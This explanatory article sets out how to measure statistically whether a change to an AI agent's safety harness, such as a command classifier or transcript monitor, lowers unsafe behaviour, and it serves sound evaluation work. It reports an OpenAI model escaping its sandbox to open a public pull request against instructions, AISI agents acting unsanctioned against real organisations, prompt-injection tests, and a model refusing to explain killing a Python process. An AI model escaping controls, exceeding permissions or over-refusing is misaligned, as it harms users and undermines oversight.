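# How to test whether a change to an AI agent's safety harness makes it safer

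## What a harness change is and why one run of each version proves little

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Software around the model reads that text, carries out any commands in it, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the agent finishes or something stops it. The harness is everything around the model that shapes what the agent can do: prompts, tools, permissions, checks and monitors. A developer can change the harness without retraining the model, and often does so to make the agent safer. To find out whether such a change worked, the developer has to run the agent many times under both the old and new harnesses and compare how often it does something unsafe. This comparison can mislead for several reasons, the most obvious of which is chance.

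A scenario is one test situation, made up of a task, an environment and a starting state. A run is one agent's attempt at one scenario, and a transcript is the full record of that run, including its messages, tool calls and results. A run counts as a failure if the agent does something that the testers defined in advance as unsafe. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses similar terms but calls a run a "trial". It also separates the transcript from the state that the agent leaves behind. The two can conflict, for example when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation, or that it left a file alone but the file is gone. The guide uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that starts and grades the runs. This is separate from the agent's own harness and has to stay fixed while the agent's harness changes.

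Anthropic points out that anyone testing "an agent" is testing a model and a harness together. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that arise when agents work in a user's workspace, covers 20 pairings of harness and model. The model that did best on the benchmark's attack measure still behaved unsafely at times, and its safety rate changed with the harness. So a result for a new harness strictly applies only to that harness with the model used in the test.

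### Kinds of harness change

Some changes narrow a permission, for example by letting an agent write only inside its project folder instead of anywhere on the machine. Others check an action before it runs. Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can delete files or send data away. A small program or a second model can inspect each command and block the dangerous ones. A change can also add a monitor that reads the transcript as it grows and raises an alarm or pauses the session. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task, changes only what the model is inclined to try, not what it is able to do.

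Running a check on old transcripts gives a useful count of the commands it would have stopped, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done next. A blocked agent may give up, ask the user or look for another way to do the same thing, and the only way to find out which is to run the agent again under the new harness.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a commercial example in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its coding agent would stop asking users to approve individual actions, since they were approving 97% of the requests anyway, and would instead pass each tool call through a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Auto mode also sets aside any user permission broad enough to let commands skip the classifier, so it combines a check with a narrower permission. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode on 72 scenarios, ten times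 each, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

That result shows little about what the check added for these models, because they resisted nearly every attack without it. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models had an average success rate of 0.09%, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Anthropic, which commissioned the test and was reporting on its own product, had other evidence, including a study in which auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands and paid human testers caught 13.6%.

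OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long stretches. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that the existing evaluations had not caught. Once, when instructed to post its results only to Slack, it got past the restrictions of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and opened a pull request, a proposed code change, on a public GitHub repository. OpenAI paused access. Its older controls had judged each action separately, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but added up to something nobody would have approved. The company therefore added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. It then replayed "a small set" of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved, with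 the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It restored limited access under monitoring.

This seems a fair basis for limited access under continued monitoring, but it is a weak measurement of the harness. OpenAI published no counts of environments, replays or catches. It had also trained the model further in the meantime, partly to help it remember its instructions over long runs, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the monitor. The company warns in a footnote that a replay may not reproduce the same misaligned action, because of randomness and because the environment is an imperfect reconstruction.

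The footnote matters because the replay set was made up of environments where the model had misbehaved at least once. If the model misbehaves in one of these environments a quarter of the time, three out of four replays will be clean on average, even without a new safeguard. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by reporting what the safeguards caught. But anyone who picks past failures, changes the harness, reruns them and counts the clean runs will see an apparent improvement even if the change did nothing.

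### A running example

In an invented example, a team has a coding agent with two harness versions. Harness A is the current version, and harness B is the same except that it adds a check before each shell command. The team has 300 scenarios in 60 scenario families. Each family contains five scenarios built from the same template or environment, and their results tend to be correlated. The team runs every scenario four times under each harness, which gives 1,200 transcripts per harness.

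Of the 1,200 runs under each harness, 96 (8.0%) end in failure under harness A and 60 (5.0%) under harness B. Does the lower failure rate mean that B is safer?

A drop of 36 failures may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1,200 transcripts come from only 300 scenarios, and those from only 60 families. Harness A also wouldn't produce exactly 96 failures again if the team reran it unchanged. The team needs to know how much the count varies between identical runs before it can interpret the difference.

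### Why identical runs part ways

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick something other than the most probable token. Two runs from the same starting point differ even at temperature 0, where the model should in theory always pick the most probable token and produce the same text each time.

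*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs. The study combined three models with two harnesses (which it calls scaffolds) and ran each pairing at temperature 0 and at the model's recommended temperature, making twelve configurations. Each configuration ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which the agent must fix a reported fault in real software and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. This produced 60,000 transcripts. Nothing changed between a configuration's ten runs, so any difference in their scores is noise.

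The gap between the best and worst of the ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across configurations. In one harness, the model Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the tasks on its worst pass and 26.4% on its best. A team that happened to get the low pass before a change and the high pass after it would have measured a five-point gain even if the change did nothing.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not help, as scores for the same model in the same harness still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The hardware rounds its arithmetic, and the order of operations depends on how the server splits up and batches its work, so two nearly tied tokens can swap rank between runs. Tools and environments add more variation. A team therefore can't make one run per scenario sufficient by setting the temperature to 0, and doing so may also change the agent it is testing. Another of the models, DeepSWE-preview,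 solved 31.4% of the tasks on average at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, a difference far too large to be noise.

Small differences grow because each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. Bjarnason and colleagues measured where two runs of the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median was the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, in transcripts many thousands of tokens long. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. The transcripts were identical for 93 tokens, then one began a sentence about searching for a certain piece of code and the other a sentence about checking the source. In the first run, the agent searched inside one file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the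 second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

All of this evidence is about whether agents complete tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues did not measure safety, and their percentages do not carry over to failure rates of 5% or 8%. The mechanism should carry over, since whether an agent reaches an unsafe command also depends on the path it took, and there is some direct evidence that it does. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools over long tasks, ran each attack several times and counted it as a failure if any run ended in an unsafe completion. This count cannot fall as runs are added, but it would stay flat if each attack either always worked or never did. It rose for every model, so some attacks worked in only some of the runs.

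Totals can still hold fairly steady between runs. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), another agent-safety benchmark, ran one configuration through the same 60 cases three times. The overall rate of successful attacks changed little, and in 27 of 30 risk categories the count moved by at most one case. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents on the quality of their work, found both steady totals and changing individual results. Over five identical repeats, its overall score had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only 0.94 points on a scale of 100, but 16 of its 32 test points passed in some repeats and failed in others. Most of these flips cancel in the total. The variation that remains matters when the improvement one hopes to see is small, and a gain of three points is small enough.

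### Telling a difference from noise

Statisticians have standard tools for this. Suppose the team in the running example had run each scenario only once per harness and seen the same failure percentages as before, with 24 failures in 300 under A and 15 in 300 under B.

The test tries to rule out the null hypothesis, which here is that the two harnesses have the same true failure rate. If every scenario had a 6.5% chance of failure under both harnesses, which is the rate in the pooled results, two passes of 300 runs would still differ by nine or more failures, in either direction, about 16% of the time. That 16% is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. The calculation assumes that the harnesses are equal, so the p-value is not the probability that B is no safer than A, although it is easy to misread it that way.

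Before looking at the data, the team picks a significance level, usually 5%. This is how often it is willing to declare a difference when there is none. A p-value of 0.16 is well above 0.05, so the hasty team could not claim an improvement.

Nor could it claim that the check was useless. The test has low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a true difference of a stated size. If the true rates were 8% and 5%, a single pass under each harness would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Most teams with a check that worked this well would therefore get an inconclusive result and might discard the check.

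Detecting a small improvement takes many runs. At the median level of noise in their data, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point gain takes 9 passes per agent and detecting a one-point gain takes 36, with a 5% significance level and 80% power. Each pass covers all 500 tasks, so each version needs 4,500 runs in the first case and 18,000 in the second. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

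A p-value doesn't measure the size of an improvement, which is often what people need to know for a decision about safety. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a failure rate p from n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 24 failures in 300 comes to 1.6 percentage points. A confidence interval uses the standard error to put a range around the estimate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives the usual formula for a 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the hasty team's difference between A and B, the standard error is about 2.0 points, and the interval runs from B being 0.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

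These calculations assume that runs are independent and equally likely to fail. Real scenarios differ in difficulty and come in related families, so the test on the full 2,400 transcripts has to account for both.

### An interval around a real count

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The observed rate of 8.2% is close to harness A's rate.

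With so few events, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate becomes unreliable, because it is always symmetric and can extend below zero. The Wilson interval avoids these problems. It contains every true rate p that would make the observed rate unsurprising, meaning every p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed rate. For 10 events in 122, it runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. The upper end is more than three times the lower, so a harness change that halved the true rate could easily go undetected.

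AISI wanted to see the most that the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also misled the agent into treating the challenge as unsolvable within its rules. The 8.2% therefore does not estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

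Even for the test as AISI ran it, the interval is only an illustration. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None were among the 44 runs with five other models, so the pooled rate of 8.2% does not describe any of the seven models. The Wilson formula also assumes independent runs, and these were not fully independent because some later agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left behind.

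## Deciding in advance what "safer" will mean

All of these calculations take the number of failures as given, but someone first has to decide what counts as a failure, and that decision can determine which harness looks safer. According to Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The same is true of a harness.

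The guide describes a safety evaluation as measuring how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be, rather than what the model can do. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that Anthropic also separates observational tests, which look at how a model behaves, from causal tests, which look at whether an intervention changed the behaviour. A harness comparison is a causal test, so the model, scenarios and scoring rules have to stay the same while the harness changes.

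### Which acts count as failures

The team in the running example needs a definition that two people could apply to the same transcript and get the same result. "Deletes or overwrites a file outside the project folder without the user's permission" might work, but "dangerous behaviour" is too vague.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the five kinds of failure that the company tested for in its GPT-6.2 models: getting round restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive or unpermitted actions, carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. A check on shell commands might prevent many destructive actions and have no effect on whether the agent misleads anyone. If a team testing the check pooled all five kinds, the failures it can't prevent would make its effect look smaller. If the team counted only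 destructive commands, it would miss an agent that responds to a block by hiding what it did. It is better to name one main outcome and count the others separately.

Blocked attempts are harder to classify. Suppose the agent tries to delete a user's files under harness B and the check stops it. If the attempt counts as a failure, even a perfect check may show no benefit. If it doesn't count, an agent that tries more dangerous things under B can still look safer. The team cares mostly about what happens to users, so it counts a run as a failure only if the unsafe command takes effect, and it records blocked attempts as a second outcome.

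One run may also contain several unsafe acts. According to Business Standard, Anthropic fails a whole simulated conversation if any response in it is inappropriate. The same rule suits agents, because careful steps elsewhere in a run don't restore a deleted database. But the rule gives longer runs more chances to fail, so a harness that cuts runs short will lower the failure rate even if each step is just as risky.

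Failures also differ in severity. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) grade the worst violation in each run as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their safety score is 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation), where the last term is the average weight among runs with a violation. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of runs, always at medium severity, scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, the same as an agent that breaks one in 5% of runs, always at high severity.

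### Which scenarios the rate covers

A failure rate is an average over scenarios, so changing the mix of scenarios can change which harness has the lower rate. For example, half of a team's test scenarios might be routine maintenance, while the other half contain instructions planted by an attacker. If the agent fails in 4% of routine runs and 12% of hostile ones under harness A, and in 5% of both under harness B, the overall failure rates are 8% for A and 5% for B. But if only one live run in twenty is hostile, the rates in live use are 4.4% for A and 5% for B, so A is safer. B is safer only if more than one run in eight is hostile. The team can reweight its results to match live use only if it knows the live mix and has kept separate results for each kind of scenario.

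Faulty scenarios distort the rate too. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service requests. Earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. On the 26 sound tasks, measured safety was better for nearly every agent. It is better to look for such errors before the runs, because a team that discards scenarios afterwards can easily find more fault with the ones where its new harness did badly.

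### Runs that crash, stall or end in refusal

A harness can lower the failure rate by stopping the agent from working. B's check might do nothing to prevent unsafe commands, but hang in 450 of the 1,200 runs before the agent has done anything. The other 750 runs would fail at the same 8% rate as under A, which makes 60 failures. B's failure rate over all 1,200 runs would then be 5.0%, the same as in the running example.

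Leaving out the 450 dead runs gives 60 in 750, or 8.0%, which is the right answer in this case, but leaving out dead runs is generally risky. If the check tends to hang on long, complicated tasks, and those are also where agents do the most damage, the runs that finish under B will be the easy ones. Their failure rate would be low even if the check is useless. Some runs also crash after the agent has deleted something, and dropping them removes real failures.

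The safer rule is to keep every run that started, count any unsafe act before the run stopped, and report the share of tasks completed next to the failure rate. Clinical trials use a similar principle called intention to treat, which counts patients who stop taking a drug in the group assigned to take it. A crash in B's own check counts as part of B's result, but the team may repeat a run if the test machine loses power, provided it wrote this rule down first and applies it to both harnesses.

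Refusals raise the same problem less obviously. OpenAI once tested Anthropic's Claude models for hallucination, or stating false things as fact, and compared them with its own older models o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI took this as a sign that they were aware of their uncertainty, but noted that the refusals made them less useful. A model that declines to answer can't give a false answer, so the ranking depends heavily on whether a refusal counts as a success, a failure or neither.

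Anthropic's November guidance, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. The model could score well on a test of refusals and still leave a person in crisis without support or a route to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. In biology and cybersecurity, it wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that would enable harm.

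The harmless half of such a test has to include requests that look dangerous. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that adding a few hundred safety examples to a model's training made it much safer, with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many examples, the model would refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), saying that this was unethical and illegal. For the coding agent, the equivalent is a scenario in which the user asks it to delete files, such as those in an old build folder.

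Harm and over-refusal don't have to move in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* reports 45% fewer unnecessary refusals with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and the company says its safeguards against harmful content stayed strong. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. For a decision about a harness, it is better to keep the two rates separate, because a combined score, though convenient for ranking models, can stay level while one rate improves and the other gets worse.

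### Four totals that can disagree

A team that agrees on the labels can still add up the failures in several ways. The average failure rate counts every failure equally. Expected harm per run is the sum, over each kind of failure, of its rate times its severity. A team can also look only at the rate of catastrophic failures, or at the chance of at least one catastrophe over some number of live runs. If each run independently has a probability p of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

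Suppose harness B cuts ordinary failures from 8% to 5%, as before, but raises catastrophic ones from 0.01% to 0.05%. These rates are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible. An agent that can't delete files one at a time might write a script that wipes the whole directory, and the check might examine only the harmless-looking command that starts the script. If an ordinary failure has a severity of 1 and a catastrophe has a severity of 10,000, expected harm per run is 0.08 × 1 + 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1.08 under A, and 0.05 × 1 + 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5.05 under B.

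| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | about 8% | about 5% |
| Expected harm per run | 1.08 | 5.05 |
| Catastrophic failure rate | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Chance of a catastrophe in 1,000 live runs | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| Chance of a catastrophe in 10,000 live runs | 63.2% | 99.3% |

B is safer on the first row and more dangerous on all the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is most informative for a limited trial. Over 100,000 runs, it is close to 100% under both harnesses, even though the team should expect about 10 catastrophes under A and 50 under B.

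The planned test would probably not reveal any of this. The chance that 1,200 runs of each harness contain no catastrophe is 0.9999^1200 × 0.9995^1200, or about 49%. In that case, the team would see only the drop in ordinary failures and conclude that B is safer. OpenAI similarly says of live monitoring that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic.

Calculating expected harm from the sample doesn't solve the problem. With 96 ordinary failures and no catastrophe, the estimate for harness A is 0.08. One catastrophe in the 1,200 runs would raise it to about 8.4. The true value is 1.08, and no possible count of catastrophes gives an estimate close to it.

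The weight of 10,000 is also arbitrary, and the choice of weight can decide the result. Rabanser and colleagues weight a high-severity violation only four times as heavily as a low-severity one. If ordinary failures count as low severity and catastrophes as high, B comes out safer on their formula, with a score of 0.987 against 0.980 for A.

The usual reply is to drop the weights and report each severity class separately. Engineers in other fields already do this for the worst class. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and a reduction in minor faults can't make up for missing that target. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Instead, they treat safety as a hard constraint, which any worsening violates.

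Reporting the two classes of failure separately is the better default, but it doesn't settle which harness to choose when one class falls and the other rises. B prevents 0.03 ordinary failures per run and adds 0.0004 catastrophes, so the two harnesses are equally harmful if a catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.0004 = 75 times as bad as an ordinary failure. Choosing B implies that a catastrophe is no more than 75 times as bad. The team only has to decide whether wiping a customer's database is worse than 75 stray file edits, which is much easier than defending a weight of 10,000.

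### Safety, consistency and accuracy

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. One agent with an 8% failure rate might fail every time in 24 of the 300 scenarios and never in the rest, while another might have an 8% chance of failing in each scenario. The first agent is easier to fix, because a developer can study the 24 scenarios. Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of the agent's attempts that succeed, and averaging the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If p is instead the share of runs in each scenario that are safe, the first agent scores 1 and the second about 0.71.

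Their paper separates accuracy from twelve such measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on each task in τ-bench and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. Accuracy rose over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

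Safety improved more. On τ-bench the newest models broke markedly fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity, though rare severe ones persisted. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. A gain in accuracy or consistency is therefore poor evidence of a gain in safety. The study can't show how a harness change affects accuracy, consistency or safety, because it used only one harness per benchmark. It also relied on a language model to label violations and left deliberate attacks out of its definition of safety.

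### Better, not worse, or equivalent

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety evaluations are experiments and should be interpreted with the same care, by asking what the test measured and which claims that supports. A harness comparison can test any of three claims about d, the failure rate under B minus the failure rate under A. The first is that B is safer, or d < 0. The second, called non-inferiority, is that B is not worse by more than a margin m, or d < m. The third is that the two are equivalent, or −m < d < m.

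The first claim suits a change meant to improve safety. Non-inferiority suits a change made for another reason, such as a cheaper monitor that only has to be nearly as safe as the old one. Equivalence suits a change that should not affect safety in either direction, such as a rewrite of the harness code.

Finding no significant difference doesn't establish equivalence. The hasty team, with one run per scenario, had an interval from B being 0.9 points worse to 6.9 points better, so B might have prevented most of A's failures. If the team had fixed a margin of one point beforehand, it could have claimed non-inferiority, because even the worst end of the interval is within that margin, but it couldn't have done so with a margin of half a point. A team that picked its margin after seeing the interval would probably choose one that the result met.

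One way to choose a margin is to work out how many extra failures it would allow in live use. If the agent does 10,000 runs a month, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 100 extra failures a month. The people responsible for the agent can then decide whether B's other benefits justify that many. The starting failure rate matters too, because one extra point doubles a rate of 1% but raises a rate of 8% by only an eighth.

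Catastrophes need a much tighter margin, because a one-point margin would allow a catastrophic failure rate about a hundred times harness A's. Tighter margins take more runs to test, so a team may be tempted to choose a margin that fits its budget. If that margin is too loose to be acceptable, the team should drop the claim or find another way to test it.

Losses within the margin can also add up. With a margin of one point, five changes in a row could each pass and together leave the agent five points worse. Comparing each new version with a fixed older version, as well as with the one just before it, prevents this.

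Usefulness needs its own margin, because an agent that does less has fewer chances to do harm. This margin can't be the same as the one for safety, since an unfinished task usually wastes some of the user's time, while an unsafe command may destroy their files. The team might require that B's task completion rate be at most two percentage points below A's, and that its refusal rate on harmless requests be at most one point above A's. The version of B that hung in 450 runs would fall far short of the first requirement.

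None of these claims establishes that B is safe enough to use, because B can be safer than A and still be too dangerous. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a website that accompanies the reliability paper, recommends minimum thresholds for safety and consistency before deployment. A team can set such thresholds in addition to its margins.

### What to write down before the runs

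Writing all this down first, which researchers call pre-registration, matters because the same transcripts can support different conclusions. In the example of the hanging check, B's failure rate was 5.0% or 8.0% depending on how the team treated the dead runs. A team that knows both figures and wants B to succeed can find a sensible-sounding reason to choose the lower one.

*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to state their objective before they start. It also asks them to define precisely and in operational terms what they are measuring, its scope and anything they have left out. The guidance is mainly for simpler automated tests of what models can do, but it says its practices also apply to many agent evaluations. Ryan reports that Anthropic's priorities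 are to define the measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement and report statistical uncertainty.

For the running example, the plan would fix:

- the model, both harness versions and the test infrastructure
- the definition of a failure, the severity classes and the treatment of blocked attempts
- the 300 scenarios and how much each counts towards the rate
- the four runs per scenario under each harness, and the point at which testing stops
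- the treatment of crashes, refusals and unfinished runs
- the main claim, the significance level and the margins for safety and usefulness
- what the team will do after each possible result, including an unclear one.

A plan written without data will usually contain mistakes, so it makes sense to try the definitions on a few pilot runs and leave those runs out of the comparison. The Network's guidance allows evaluators to refine their scoring rules on early outputs if they document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

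A team can't list every possible failure in advance. OpenAI's existing evaluations, for example, had not caught the behaviour that led its internal model to open a public pull request. If the team finds a failure it didn't list, it should search the transcripts from both harnesses for the same behaviour and report the results separately from the planned count. It can add the behaviour to its definition of failure for the next test.

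## Laying out the runs and working out how many are needed

The plan in the running example is to run each of 300 scenarios four times under each harness. Whether that is enough depends on where the noise comes from, because repeating a scenario removes only some of it.

### Two kinds of noise

Some scenarios lead the agent into failure more often than others, so a team that had written a different 300 would have measured a different failure rate. Chance within each scenario adds to this, since identical runs can end differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds the two together:

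variance of the measured rate = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Here n is the number of scenarios, K is the number of runs of each, and x is a scenario's chance of failure. Var(x) measures how much that chance differs between scenarios. E[σ²] is the variance of a single run within a scenario, x(1 − x), averaged across scenarios. Increasing K shrinks only the second term, while increasing n shrinks both.

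Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of the variance comes from repeated runs of the same question and how much comes from differences between questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical work at the US government's standards institute, compares two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One set has word problems about small tables, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more between table questions than between logic questions. A tester would therefore learn less from repeating the table questions than from repeating the logic ones.

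The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from differences between scenarios, Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ²]). If it is 1, every scenario either always fails or never does, so repeating a scenario adds no information. If it is 0, all scenarios are equally risky, and a repeat is as informative as a new scenario. The running example assumes an ICC of 0.4 under both harnesses. A single run under harness A has a variance of 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, of which about 0.029 comes from differences between scenarios and 0.044 from chance. Under harness B, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, with 0.019 from differences between scenarios and 0.0285 from chance.

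Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC of agents, though for accuracy, not safety. They ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA, the set of assistant tasks mentioned earlier. On GAIA's three difficulty levels, the ICC was 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63 for GPT-5. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight set-ups. Chance therefore accounted for between about a quarter and 70% of the variance.

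Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, and they advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it. This seems wrong, because the ICC also depends on how much the tasks differ. On the hardest GAIA tasks, GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's, but the published figures imply that GPT-5's variance within a task was also about twice as large (0.094 against 0.044). GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of those tasks, so its results hardly differed between tasks. A safety test can have a low ICC for the same reason if the agent is almost always safe in almost every scenario. For planning, a team needs the variance between tasks and the variance within them more than it needs the ICC.

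A pilot can estimate both E[σ²] and Var(x). If a scenario fails in a share p̂ of its K pilot runs, then K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂) estimates its variance within the scenario, and the average over scenarios estimates E[σ²]. The variance of the p̂ values overstates Var(x) because each p̂ includes random error, so the team has to subtract E[σ²]/K. Mustahsan and colleagues don't make this correction, which probably explains why their ICC for GPT-4o on the hardest tasks fell from 0.43 with two runs per task to 0.30 with 64.

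In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write solutions to 99 programming problems, five times under each of two prompts, and found that two or three runs per problem gave a usable estimate. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling tasks with different average scores can also inflate an ICC. A team that plans to report routine and hostile scenarios separately should estimate their variances separately too.

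Lowering the temperature changes the agent and can also make the noise harder to remove. In an example from Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being correct is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

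### These scenarios or scenarios like them

The team might want to know whether B is safer on these 300 scenarios or on the kind of scenario they stand for. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two measures benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report that NIST's page summarises. For a claim about the fixed set, the only source of error is chance variation between runs of the same scenario. A claim about similar scenarios also has to allow for chance in which ones the team happened to write, so its interval is wider. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on similar questions.

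Treating every run as independent gives the wrong interval, whether the claim is about new problems or a fixed set. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the interval computed this way was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and twice as wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of models. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes nine passes, but this applies only to a fixed set of tasks, because they used only the variation between passes over the same 500 tasks.

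If the scenarios are past incidents that the team never wants to see again, the result only needs to cover that fixed set. For a release decision, the wider claim is usually the relevant one, because users will bring their own tasks. But "scenarios like these" is a vague population. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on a website, and they call it an idealisation to treat those problems as a random sample. Scenarios that a safety team wrote by hand are probably even less like a random sample.

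### Laying out the runs

Both harnesses should face the same scenarios, because with separate sets one could look safer just by having an easier set. With a shared set, any difficulty that affects both harnesses equally cancels in the difference. A shared set also needs fewer scenarios, and how many fewer depends on how far the scenarios that are risky under A are also risky under B. The running example assumes a correlation of 0.6 between a scenario's chance of failure under A and its chance under B. By the formula derived below, a shared set then needs 334 scenarios at four runs each, while separate sets would need 581 for each harness.

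The team should also run A and B on each scenario close together in time, in random order, and spread the repeats over several days. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, though Anthropic had not measured this formally. If a team runs all of A overnight and all of B at midday, more of B's runs may time out, which could make B look safer, as the hanging check did.

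Both harnesses also have to be tested on the same model version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that providers update models without changing their names. It cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A team that saved harness A's results last month should therefore run A again alongside B.

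The machines used for the runs can affect the results. Anthropic ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks, and changed only the memory and processing power available to each run. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under the strict limits and 0.5% without limits.

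Giving both harnesses the same limits may not be enough, because B's check itself uses memory. Under a tight limit, the system might kill more of B's runs before the agent does anything unsafe. Anthropic advises setting the level at which the system kills a run well above the amount it guarantees. On Terminal-Bench, a ceiling of three times the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1% without a significant change in the score.

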